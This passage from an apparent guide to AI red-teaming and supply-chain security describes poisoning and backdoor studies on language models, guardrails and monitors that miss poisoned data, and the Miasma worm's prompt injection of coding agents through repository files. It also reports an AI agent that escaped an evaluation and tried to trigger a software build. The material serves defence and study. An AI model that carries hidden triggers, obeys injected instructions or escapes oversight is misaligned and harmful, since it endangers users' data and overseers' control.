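A prompt-only test covers the agent for a few days around its release. By asking the lifecycle questions, the shop would learn that the adapter's seller can send an update a month later, after which the test results would no longer describe the product the shop runs. Majumdar and colleagues propose the stages but have not tested them. They acknowledge that some cybersecurity practices may not transfer to AI systems, whose behaviour varies from one run to the next.

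The three aids overlap enough that a small team does not need to complete all of them. The shop could write its main threats in Microsoft's five parts, then use the lifecycle stages and the question bank to look for threats it missed.

### Checking the list against public catalogues

Once the shop has its own list, it can compare it with other people's. It helps to do this second, because a planner who starts from a catalogue tends to adopt its categories, as testers do when they reuse a dataset, and may miss a threat specific to the shop, such as the false delivery report.

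MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version contained 66 techniques, 46 narrower sub-techniques and 33 case studies. MITRE (2026) reports that its Secure AI project helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, with wider coverage of agents. ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. The grade "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The shop can use these grades to choose tests, and may prefer to start with techniques that attackers have used outside a laboratory.

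ATLAS alone is not enough. When Microsoft's testers classified the steps of their attack on the video application, all three techniques came from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A planner who consulted only ATLAS might have missed them. The two catalogues are becoming less distinct. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) list new AI-focused techniques in the October 2026 release.

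OWASP's lists are shorter and easier to use in a meeting. In August, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) released a new edition of its Top 10 risks for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists them in order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs), supply chain, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in how retrieval systems store and search text, and improper handling of output. The furniture shop needs both this list and its companion list for agents. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from the security company Invicti, explains that the first list treats the model as a component of an application and the second as an actor with tools and memory.

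Supply chain is fourth and poisoning fifth on the first list, so a plan that tests only prompts already looks incomplete. But no entry concerns the number of attackers or when an attack takes effect. A planner could therefore include a test for all ten entries and still assume a single attacker whose attack works immediately.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning helps to fill in the details. It sorts attacks by type of AI system, lifecycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's knowledge is easy to forget. A courier's employee who knows the format of the messages between the two agents can try attacks that a customer cannot, even if neither has a password to the shop's systems. All these catalogues change, so the plan should name the version used of each.

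### Rules of engagement in practice

The system owner and the testers agree rules of engagement, which use the threat model to set what the testers may do. In Sinha and colleagues' division of duties, the owner settles the scope and the testers' legal protection, says which attackers to imitate and what outputs it wants, and lets the testers publish vulnerabilities after a grace period. The testers draw on their experience to help shape the rules, then follow them. The two sides also decide who will tell other affected parties about a flaw, such as other buyers of the adapter if the shop's testers find a weakness in it.

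Like the firm with the email assistant, the shop can give permission only for what it controls. It can let testers create several customer accounts and act as a group, which a standard one-tester agreement may not allow. It can let them place doctored documents in the store, with a record of each so that someone can remove it afterwards. It can cap test refunds and name a person with the authority to stop the exercise. But the courier must agree before anyone attacks its agent, and the AI company must agree before anyone goes beyond normal use of its model. If either refuses, the testers need a substitute, such as a program that imitates the courier's agent.

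*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists the testers' expertise, the size of the team, the length of the engagement and the testers' starting access to internal code as details that a specification for demanding exercises might fix in advance. To imitate the most capable attackers, it recommends giving testers insider credentials, physical access to facilities and detailed knowledge of the system. It also recommends testing the access controls around training data and saved copies of a model. Giving testers some access at the start is useful even for a furniture shop, which doesn't need to imitate a foreign intelligence service. Testers who start with a junior employee's login can find out in an afternoon whether that employee could rewrite the refund policy. If they had to steal a login first, they might spend the whole engagement failing to get one.

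The agreement must then be turned into instructions for each tester. In their 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues describe instructions as an easy way to influence testing, because redrafting them takes almost no extra computing. The shop could tell one tester to obtain a refund by writing product reviews and another to do it through the courier. If it just told both to make the agent misbehave, they would probably start in the same chat window.

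### Dividing a limited budget

The shop can examine a threat in four ways, and they differ in cost and in what they can establish.

A live test attacks the running service through test accounts. It includes the real filters and monitoring, but a mistake could affect customers. A sandbox test attacks an isolated copy, where testers can safely try attacks such as poisoning the retrieval store. The results are informative only if the copy resembles the live system, so OWASP AI Exchange recommends using the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and settings.

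The guide explains how to test parts separately. To test the retrieval store, testers should send a doctored document through the normal loading process and confirm that the agent can retrieve it before checking whether the agent obeys it. Pasting the text into the chat doesn't test whether the store would accept it. Testers should also bypass the model and send improper requests directly to the tools' access controls. If the refund limit exists only in the system prompt, nothing will enforce it once an attacker gets the model to ignore that instruction. Before attacking any control, testers should check that it works in normal use. Otherwise, they can't tell whether it failed under attack or never worked.

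In a discussion exercise, staff talk through an attack without carrying it out. Majumdar and colleagues recommend pre-mortems, in which a team imagines before starting a project that it has failed and asks why. They also want managers, lawyers and risk staff to take part in red-teaming. A two-hour discussion could reveal that nobody reviews changes to the refund policy, but not whether the agent would follow a fraudulent version.

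Supplier evidence consists of documents, such as the adapter firm's records of its training data or the AI company's test results. It costs little, and for the rented base model it may be all the shop can get. It is weakest against a dishonest supplier, who can send reassuring documents with a compromised product.

Suppose the shop has 30 days of testers' time. It might divide them like this:

| Test | Method | Cells | Days |
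|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the base model, system prompt and tools through the chat window | Live | 3 | 8 |
| Load a doctored product review | Sandbox | 1 | 4 |
| Make small refund claims from several accounts | Sandbox | 1 | 5 |
| Send hidden instructions through an imitation of the courier's agent | Sandbox | 1 | 4 |
| Look for a hidden behaviour in the adapter | Sandbox | 1 | 5 |
| Talk through an insider changing the system prompt or the store | Discussion | 4 | 2 |
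| Review documents on the base model and tools | Supplier evidence | 4 | 2 |

The shop would run attacks in seven of the 36 cells, discuss four and rely on suppliers' documents for another four. That leaves 21 unexamined, 11 of which involve coordinated groups. Tested coverage rises from 8% to 19%, and the shop should not add the eight cells covered by discussion or documents to that figure, because nobody attacked anything in them. Including a poisoned document, a group and a delayed behaviour in the plan is a larger gain than the higher percentage, although more than a quarter of the time still goes to the chat window.

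Knowing what the system can do also helps save days of testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that some small models can't read text in encodings such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Testing such a model with instructions hidden in base64 would probably waste time.

### Human and automated testers

The shop also has to decide how much of this work to automate. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of figures on this question. It analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 challenges on Crucible, a public site where players try to break the defences of language models. Each case in the comparison is one person working on one challenge. Cases that used any automation eventually succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those done by hand. The success rate was 76.9% for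 automation alone and 63.1% for a mixture of automated and manual work.

Automated attacks outperformed manual ones mainly because they made more attempts. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged eight. In one challenge, an automated session obtained protected information from a database on its 614th attempt. In another, a person working by hand got a model to reveal a secret on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a riddle.

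When manual work succeeded, it was often faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated work. These medians differ by a factor of nearly eight, but the paper elsewhere gives the advantage as 5.2 times, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Mulla and colleagues also warn that people rarely write a program for a puzzle they can solve in five minutes, which leaves the harder challenges to automation. Players also chose their own methods, and those who could write an attack program were probably more skilled and determined than the rest, which may explain some of the difference in success. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and sells red-teaming tools.

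*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two more reasons to be cautious about such comparisons. Human participants in open competitions range from experts to beginners, so their average result can understate what a skilled attacker could do. Each attempt also takes a person much more effort than it takes a program, which may make thousands of attempts where a person makes ten. For a buyer, the cost per serious flaw found would be a better measure than the success rate, but Mulla and colleagues don't report it.

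Hiring more people doesn't necessarily widen a test. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) notes that crowdsourced testers tend to write prompts from a template, which adds little coverage, and that the expense of human labelling limits the number and variety of tests. Automation can reduce set-up time as well as testing time. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) say that their agent assembles attacks from a plain-English description and does in hours what used to take weeks. They too work for Dreadnode, and their main demonstration was an attack on a single model, Meta's Llama Scout, with a success rate of about 85%. It doesn't show that an agent could prepare the shop's test of the courier connection as quickly.

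The Crucible results have the same limitation, because every challenge involved sending prompts to a model or an application built on one. In the shop's grid, the results apply most directly to the three chat cells. Automation probably makes those cells cheaper to test, and the savings may be best spent on paying people to work on the other 33.

People also have to judge some of the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues use models to score answers for simple things such as hate speech, but found this less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where they asked experts. Programs are better suited to repeating tests. A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so OWASP AI Exchange recommends reporting how often an attack succeeded instead of a single pass or fail.

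### Do rare scenarios take time from simple attacks?

Spending five days looking for a hidden behaviour in the adapter leaves less time to test attacks that are known to work. This is a serious objection, and much of the support for it comes from experienced testers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic methods often work as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. They cite a study of 100 web pages that appeared to have evaded a phishing detector, where attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. Sinha and colleagues report that cyber red teams deal with the easy flaws first because real attackers start there too.

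The objection is right about the order of work. If a customer can get an improper refund just by asking, the shop should find that out before it pays anyone to study the adapter. But simple attacks aren't limited to prompts. Microsoft's testers exploited an outdated video program, and a dishonest employee needs no special skill to rewrite the refund policy. Several of the threats the shop has neglected would be among the easiest for the right attacker to carry out.

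Records of real incidents don't clearly support spending test time on prompts either. For its 2026 list, OWASP combined a vote by practitioners, which carried three-quarters of the weight, with an analysis of incidents from public vulnerability databases. Invicti puts the number of incidents at 7,714, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP explains that companies defend against it so heavily that few successful attacks reach the databases. That is plausible, but the low count could also mean that attackers prefer other methods or that victims don't report these attacks.

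There is also evidence that testers drift towards easy attacks on their own. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, crowdsourced teams with limited time concentrated on areas where harmful answers were easy to get, and some returned to the same area repeatedly. The researchers warned that more complex risks might go completely untested. If testers decide how to divide their time, rare scenarios may get none. Setting aside days for these scenarios in advance prevents this.

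The disagreement is about what the next day of testing would find. The first day on the chat window will probably produce more than the first day on the adapter. By the ninth day, testers may mostly be finding variations on failures they have already reported, and a first look at something new could be worth more even if it is less likely to succeed. None of these sources measures when switching becomes worthwhile. The size of the possible loss also matters. OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing rare but high-impact outcomes just because testers seldom observe them.

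The objection may hold for a very small exercise. With three days instead of 30, the shop would do better to attack the chat window and the refund tool, spend an hour discussing insiders, and ask the adapter firm for its records. A half-day search for a hidden trigger would be unlikely to find one, and the shop might take the empty result as reassurance.

### Recording what the exercise leaves out

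Even the 30-day plan leaves 21 cells unexamined, so the last step is to list them while people still remember why they were left out. OWASP AI Exchange holds that "coverage gaps are findings", so it recommends deciding the minimum coverage before testing starts and reporting the untested categories explicitly.

A useful entry gives a reason that somebody could later challenge, whereas "out of scope" only repeats the decision. The shop might write, "We did not test a group attack through the courier's agent, because the courier allowed us only one test account. We will ask again when the contract comes up for renewal in March." A manager who reads this knows what remains unknown, who could change that, and when. Other entries might say that a test cost too much, that the shop could not get access, or that the possible harm was small. These reasons need different responses, since a larger budget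 would pay for an expensive test but would not get the shop access.

Weaknesses that testers find but fail to exploit need a separate entry. *AI Security Priorities* recommends deciding in advance how to treat them. Suppose the testers discover that any employee can edit the refund policy, but run out of time before checking whether the agent would act on a false one. If the shop recorded only that no attack succeeded, it would hide this weakness. With a separate entry, the shop can restrict editing rights without waiting for proof that the attack works.

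## Testing the supply chain: data, models, packages and tools

The furniture shop's agent depends on components that other people made. The AI company gathered the base model's training data before the shop became a customer, the adapter's seller chose the examples that taught the agent about returns, and the software packages change whenever their maintainers publish a new version. Testers can attack only part of this supply chain, so an exercise has to combine red-team tests with evidence from suppliers and provenance checks, which establish where a component came from and whether anyone has changed it since.

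| Stage | What someone could alter | Who can check it | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Web pages and other documents | The base model's developer | Supplier evidence |
| Base model | The model file or the numbers in it | The developer, or anyone who downloads the model | Provenance check if downloaded, supplier evidence if rented |
| Fine-tuning data and adapter | Training examples, or the websites and tools that produce them | The adapter's seller, or a buyer who obtains the data | Red-team test of the data screening |
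| Retrieval store | Policies, product pages, reviews | The shop | Red-team test |
| Software packages | A new release, or the system that builds it | The package's maintainers and the shop's engineers | Provenance check, then a sandboxed trial |
| Tools, extensions and project files | Updates, settings, instructions to the agent | The shop's engineers | Red-team test in a sandbox |

The shop's 30-day plan already covers the retrieval store, because testers will load a doctored review into a sandbox copy. The shop has much less access to the earlier stages.

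### Pretraining data

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns from a large collection of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and, if it will run an agent, use tools. Anyone can publish a web page, so an outsider can try to poison the pretraining data without breaking into any computer system.

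Researchers used to express the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. That made large models look safer, since 0.1% of a huge collection is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each run included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random.

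The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

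The same pattern appeared in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

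Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, so their experiment leaves open whether 250 documents would be enough to backdoor frontier models, which are much larger. The gibberish backdoor is only a nuisance, and most attackers would want something more useful. The researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German one. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data and past the developer's filters, perhaps with help from others who each contribute a few.

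A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed two of these questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program when the trigger appeared. After the clean post-training, the largest model issued the command for 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger.

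That figure counts a prompt as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the command. The researchers justify this by arguing that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times. The trigger was also text that could occur naturally in the victim's own requests. With a rare string that an attacker would have to plant, the rate was 10.5%. Both results used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the rate fell to 1.4%, though this was measured in only one training run. The gap between 250 documents for gibberish and half a million for a reliable action suggests that harder behaviours need more poisoned documents, although the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

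The attack success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. They may be right, but they are extrapolating from three small models to systems that are orders of magnitude larger. Many developers now also train on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and the effect of this phase on poisoning is unknown.

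Ordinary testing would have missed the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, and without the trigger the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The shop can only ask the AI company where its training text came from and how it screens that text. The answer will be only partly reassuring, because if a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, a filter has to catch nearly all of them, and Hu and colleagues wrote theirs as ordinary prose that is hard for a filter to recognise.

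### The base model

An attacker can also tamper with a model after its developer has finished training it. A crude method is to hide ordinary malicious code in the model's file, where it runs as soon as a computer loads the model. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that researchers have found such files on public download sites. Safer file formats and scanning services now deal with much of this problem, but they cover only what happens during loading. They don't catch a backdoor stored in the model's parameters, because it looks like any other ability until the trigger arrives.

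Scanning is still worth doing first. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that malicious model packages are often more reliable for an attacker than learned backdoors because they do their damage through ordinary code. An attacker who can get a victim to run a program has little reason to spend weeks training a model to misbehave.

Changing the parameters may not take weeks, though. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent. It also reports that agents running on frontier models can spot the suspicious edits. This is encouraging for anyone who holds a copy of the model, but only the AI company could check the shop's rented model. The result also concerns direct edits, and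 a backdoor learned from poisoned data may be harder to spot.

If the shop downloaded a model instead, it could compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one the publisher lists. A match would show that nobody had swapped or altered the file on the way, but not that the publisher had trained the model on clean data. Searching a finished model for an unknown trigger is harder, because backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions (Microsoft, 2026).

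### The examples that train an agent

The shop's adapter came from a small firm that trained it on examples of customer service. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) examines this part of the chain, and one of its two test environments is an online shop. It tests three points of entry. In each case, the attacker wanted an agent to do its job normally but send a user's private information to an outside address whenever a trigger appeared.

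The researchers tested each agent on two public benchmarks, τ-Bench, which has customer-service tasks such as changing an order, and WebArena, which has tasks on websites. They measured the share of tasks each agent completed and the share in which it leaked data after seeing the trigger.

The first point of entry was the training data, where an attacker posing as a data supplier mixed poisoned recordings of an agent at work into a set of clean ones. On τ-Bench, 100 poisoned examples, or 2.5% of the set, led the agent to leak data in 97.1% of tasks. The effect appeared suddenly, as 80 examples produced a rate of only 1% and 40 produced none. On WebArena, about 450 examples (1% of the set) produced a rate of 99.1%, and 225 was the smallest number with any effect.

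In the second case, the attacker publishes a base model that already contains the backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data. The leak rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench after training on up to 5,000 clean examples. On WebArena it stayed at 100%, even though the developer used a clean version of the same dataset that had been poisoned. The backdoors in this test were unusually strong, because poison made up half of the original training data for one and a quarter for the other. A weaker backdoor might not last as long. Still, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, cites other studies in which backdoored base models kept their hidden behaviour after later adaptation.

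At the third and most unusual point of entry, the attacker never touches the dataset. Developers often save money by training a smaller model on recordings of a powerful "teacher" agent browsing websites and using tools. An attacker who controls one of those websites or tools can hide instructions there, and if the teacher follows them, its mistake becomes a training example. With 200 such examples among 4,000, the smaller model leaked data in every τ-Bench task. On WebArena, with 1,242 among about 54,000, the leak rate was 91.7%, despite two rounds of automated quality checks on the recordings.

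Because the hidden instructions also served as the trigger, Boisvert and colleagues tested whether the attack was just prompt injection. They tried the same instructions on models that had not trained on the poisoned recordings. The attack worked 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, whereas it worked reliably on models that had trained on the recordings.

An owner who monitored only task performance would have seen an improvement in the poisoned agents. On τ-Bench, the model that learned from the compromised teacher completed 43.8% of its tasks, up from 22.6% before training. In a further experiment, rewarding an agent for finished tasks did not remove the backdoor. Three rounds of this training raised task completion from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the leak rate barely changed from 99.7%. The agent could leak the data and still finish the task, so the reward did not discourage leaking.

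The researchers then tested four safety models that a developer might use to screen training data. In this table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of poisoned examples the model caught, and the second is the percentage of harmless examples it flagged by mistake.

| Screening model | Poisoned data, τ-Bench | Poisoned data, WebArena | Poisoned environment, τ-Bench | Poisoned environment, WebArena |
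|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| AprielGuard | 4.3 / 6.3 | 3.2 / 0.6 | 9.7 / 6.5 | 69.3 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0 / 0.2 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8 / 51.8 | 7.5 / 9.3 | 20.8 / 50.3 | 6.6 / 6.0 |

AprielGuard's 69.3% is the only good result, but it is still too low because more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples would have remained, well above the 225 that had some effect in the earlier WebArena test. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the harmless τ-Bench data because customer records are full of addresses and card details.

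Guardrails that monitored the agent as it ran did little better. Two of them left the leak rate at 100% on τ-Bench after environment poisoning. On WebArena, the rate was 91.7% without a guardrail, 84.6% with one of them and 92.7% with the other. For backdoored base models, the researchers tested Watch the Weights, a defence that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena. The researchers attribute these false alarms to the data they used to set the baseline for normal activity, so better data might make the defence more useful.

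The success rates above may not apply to the shop. The main experiments used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and although the attack also worked on models of 14 and 32 billion, frontier models are larger. Boisvert and colleagues also retrained whole models, whereas the shop bought an adapter. Adapters are still a risk. *Model-as-a-Trojan* cites earlier work in which backdoored adapters spread as people merged and re-uploaded them.

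The table of screening results is also a good example of a positive control, because the researchers knew which examples were poisoned and could measure what each filter missed. If the adapter's seller tells the shop that its data passed a screening model, the shop should ask how many known bad examples that model caught. Granite Guardian passed all the poisoned data on τ-Bench, so a pass from it there would not show that the data was clean.

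Corporate red teams have also begun to study this threat. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers and its AI red team published work on attacks that reach coding agents through post-training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to an attacker's code running on a user's machine. Two of its authors, Bullwinkel and Minnich, also wrote up Microsoft's earlier product tests.

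### The Miasma attacks

The evidence discussed so far comes from laboratories, but in mid-2026 attackers used the software supply chain to reach developers who work with coding agents, in a campaign known as Miasma. Their malware was a worm that stole passwords and access keys, then used some of them to spread to other projects.

| Date in 2026 | What the attackers altered | What started the malicious code |
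|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Three versions of a Microsoft package for Python | A program importing the package |
| Reported 2 June | 32 Red Hat packages for JavaScript | Installing the package |
| 5 June | A Microsoft code repository | Opening it in an editor or coding agent |
| Reported 15 July | JavaScript packages from the AsyncAPI project | A program importing the package |

The June attack on Microsoft is the one most relevant to AI. Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity, a company that sells supply-chain defences, published a forensic account that day, *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (2026). According to Kurmi, someone used a contributor's compromised account to add five files to durabletask, an open-source Microsoft project. The same account had also been involved in the 19 May attack. None of the files changed the project's own code. Four were settings or instructions for popular programming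 tools, including the coding agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and the fifth was the malware. Downloading the project was safe, but opening it in one of those tools could run the malware.

Hours later, GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. Many news stories reported this as the number of infected repositories. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* does so in its title, and The Hacker News (2026) reported 73 compromised projects. However, Kurmi documents a malicious change in only one of them. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* was more careful and described the exact details of the breach as unclear.

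Microsoft told The Hacker News that it had temporarily removed some repositories while it looked for malicious content, and that it had notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded some. It later told Expert Insights that all the repositories were back after review (*Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, 2026). Only one infection is publicly confirmed among the 73 removed repositories. Microsoft may have removed the other 72 as a precaution, or some of them may also have been infected and then cleaned up.

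The removals also caused damage. One disabled repository held the tool that many companies use to publish software on Microsoft's cloud, so their automated releases immediately stopped working. More than 20 developers complained on a Microsoft forum within hours. A supply-chain exercise could also test what happens when a harmless component suddenly disappears.

Miasma was one of many such attacks that year. Kurmi links the May attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP. The security company Sophos says the group tampers with tools its targets already trust, such as LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to language models. Sophos also links the group to a theft of data from GitHub itself in May that involved a malicious extension. In October, Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analysed a code-editor add-on that used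 Claude Code's name and let attackers get back into the computer later.

### Could prompting have revealed the weakness?

If Microsoft, or a firm whose developers used the project, had tested the models behind these coding agents with thousands of hostile prompts in May, the exercise would have missed most of the June attack. Three of the four routes ran the malware through a tool's start-up settings before any model had made a decision, so it would have run even if the models had refused every harmful request in the test.

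The remaining route did depend on a model. A prompt injection, in this case a written instruction, told a coding agent to run the malware as part of setting up the project. Testers might have found that the agent would obey if they had given it a project containing hostile instructions and let it run commands. Testing only in a chat window would have given the agent no project to open. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a broadly similar demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security programme, which showed that even a clean-looking repository can endanger a coding agent and the passwords on its user's machine.

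Prompting would not have exposed the stolen account either. Kurmi offers three explanations for why the account reappeared in June. Microsoft may not have cancelled all its access after the first attack, the worm may have stolen new keys from the same person, or someone else's access may have been used with a forged name. Checking the first explanation would require a review of access records. Kurmi also recommends requiring a second person to approve every change to a project. A red team could test that rule by trying to add a harmless file without approval.

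Testing the tools themselves would have revealed more. Testers could open a project with a harmless start-up command in a sandbox and note whether the tool runs it without asking. NVIDIA's AI red team did comparable work on packages and found that a malicious package could change what OpenAI's coding agent Codex did by altering the instruction file it reads. NVIDIA acknowledges that the attacker in this scenario can already run some code on the machine, which makes the finding less alarming. The finding still shows that a compromised package can steer an agent as well as steal from a computer.

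These tests are easy to design now that everyone knows what happened in June. Before then, a planner would have had to think of opening a folder as an attack. The planner might have got that idea from an inventory of what each tool reads and runs at start-up, but not from more prompting.

### What the defences cost and what they miss

A component inventory lists every dataset, model, package and tool in a system, with its version and supplier. The shop would need one immediately after an attack. When Microsoft (2026) reported the compromise of more than 90 versions of Red Hat packages, it first advised checking systems for them, including among components installed by other components. Keeping an inventory current takes continual work, and small suppliers may not provide the details. An inventory also records only what a component is supposed to be, so it may not reveal that a version is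 malicious. During the May attack, Microsoft confirmed the removal of the malicious versions less than two hours after the first one appeared. A weekly inventory update might have missed the infected version entirely, and an instant update would have recorded it as a routine upgrade.

Waiting before upgrading helps protect against attacks as brief as that one. Microsoft recommends pinning each package to a known good version until someone has checked the next. But this also delays security fixes, which can leave a system open to attacks like the one Microsoft's testers carried out through the outdated video program. An organization that delays upgrades needs a quick way to make exceptions for urgent fixes.

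A digital signature can show which system produced a package, but not who controlled that system at the time. When a supplier signs a package or model, the customer's computer checks that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the contents since. In the Red Hat case, every check would have succeeded because the attackers had got into the system that builds and publishes the packages, and the malicious versions carried authentic signatures. The malware could then forge similar credentials for the next packages it infected.

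After the attack on durabletask, Kurmi recommended that projects replace long-lived publishing passwords with a scheme that issues temporary permission to an approved build system. That would address the theft of a publishing password in May, but the Red Hat attackers published through just such a scheme because they controlled the build system it trusted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore recommends isolating the machines that build software and checking that a clean-looking release came from an uncompromised build. The paper's main example comes from what it calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which the attacker was an AI agent that had escaped from an evaluation. The agent gained limited permission to change source code and tried to start an automated build, but the attempt was blocked and no public software changed.

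A sandboxed trial tests what a component does rather than where it came from. The shop installs the new package on an isolated machine with fake passwords and customer records, then watches for files it shouldn't open and addresses it shouldn't contact. This takes staff time for every upgrade, and the trial will miss malicious code unless it includes the step that triggers it. In June, Microsoft advised companies to block the scripts that run when a package is installed. By July that was not enough, because a new set of packages ran Miasma's code when a program imported them (Microsoft, 2026), so a trial that stopped after installation would have missed it.

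Malware can also behave differently in a test. The code in the Red Hat packages shut itself down on computers with certain regional settings, and its makers could restrict it to automated build systems. In the July packages, the password-stealing code was switched off, but the attackers could have turned it on later. A sandbox might have shown the package contacting its controllers, but no theft. A test that finds nothing suspicious is most convincing when the test machine closely resembles the real one and the same monitoring has already caught a harmless test program doing something suspicious.

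Limiting permissions is the one defence that works even when nobody knows which component is bad. If the shop's agent can contact only the payments company, the courier and the shop's own servers, a backdoor can't send customer records directly to a stranger. Hu and colleagues favour this approach for agents in general, because an attacker's command has to run somewhere, whatever triggered it. They suggest sandboxes, lists of approved commands and human confirmation for risky ones. These controls make more work for the shop's staff, who have to approve new connections and may stop reading confirmation requests if the agent sends too many.

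Permissions also can't stop an agent from misusing powers it needs. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker who can't reach an outside address could aim for something else, such as deleting data or emailing it through an approved connection. The furniture shop's agent must be able to read orders and pay refunds, so a backdoored adapter could make it do both for the wrong person. A limit on the size of each refund, enforced by the payment tool, would reduce the loss but wouldn't stop a series of refunds within the limit.

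## Testing for hidden and time-delayed triggers

The furniture shop's plan sets aside five days to look for a hidden behaviour in the adapter. Permission limits would reduce the damage it could do, but the shop still wants to know whether it exists. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it, because a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears, and the testers don't know what the trigger is.

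Models with known backdoors can behave normally when the trigger is absent. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested 41 models that had learned to repeat a hostile phrase in response to a trigger. On 57 prompts without the trigger, 35 of the models never produced the phrase, but 40 of the 41 produced it at least 96% of the time on 57 prompts with the trigger. A tester who used only the trigger-free prompts would have passed 35 compromised models, and a thousand more such prompts would probably not have caught many of them.

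Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes a warning from the security company ProjectDiscovery that a backdoor's trigger might be a customer's name or "a date that hasn't come yet". The warning concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and particularly copies that someone has edited, for example by adding an adapter.

The shop's options depend on what it can access. It has the adapter file but rents the base model, which the adapter needs to work.

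| Way of looking | Access it needs | Could the shop do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vary dates and contexts in a sandbox | A working copy of the agent | Yes |
| Compare files with the publisher's originals | The files and a trusted fingerprint | For the adapter only |
| Scan the model for likely triggers | All the parameters, and the model's internal activity | No, but the AI company could |
| Watch for internal signs of a trigger | The model's internal activity as it runs | No, but the AI company could |
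| Suppress a trigger without finding it | Permission to change or retrain the parameters | Perhaps for the adapter |

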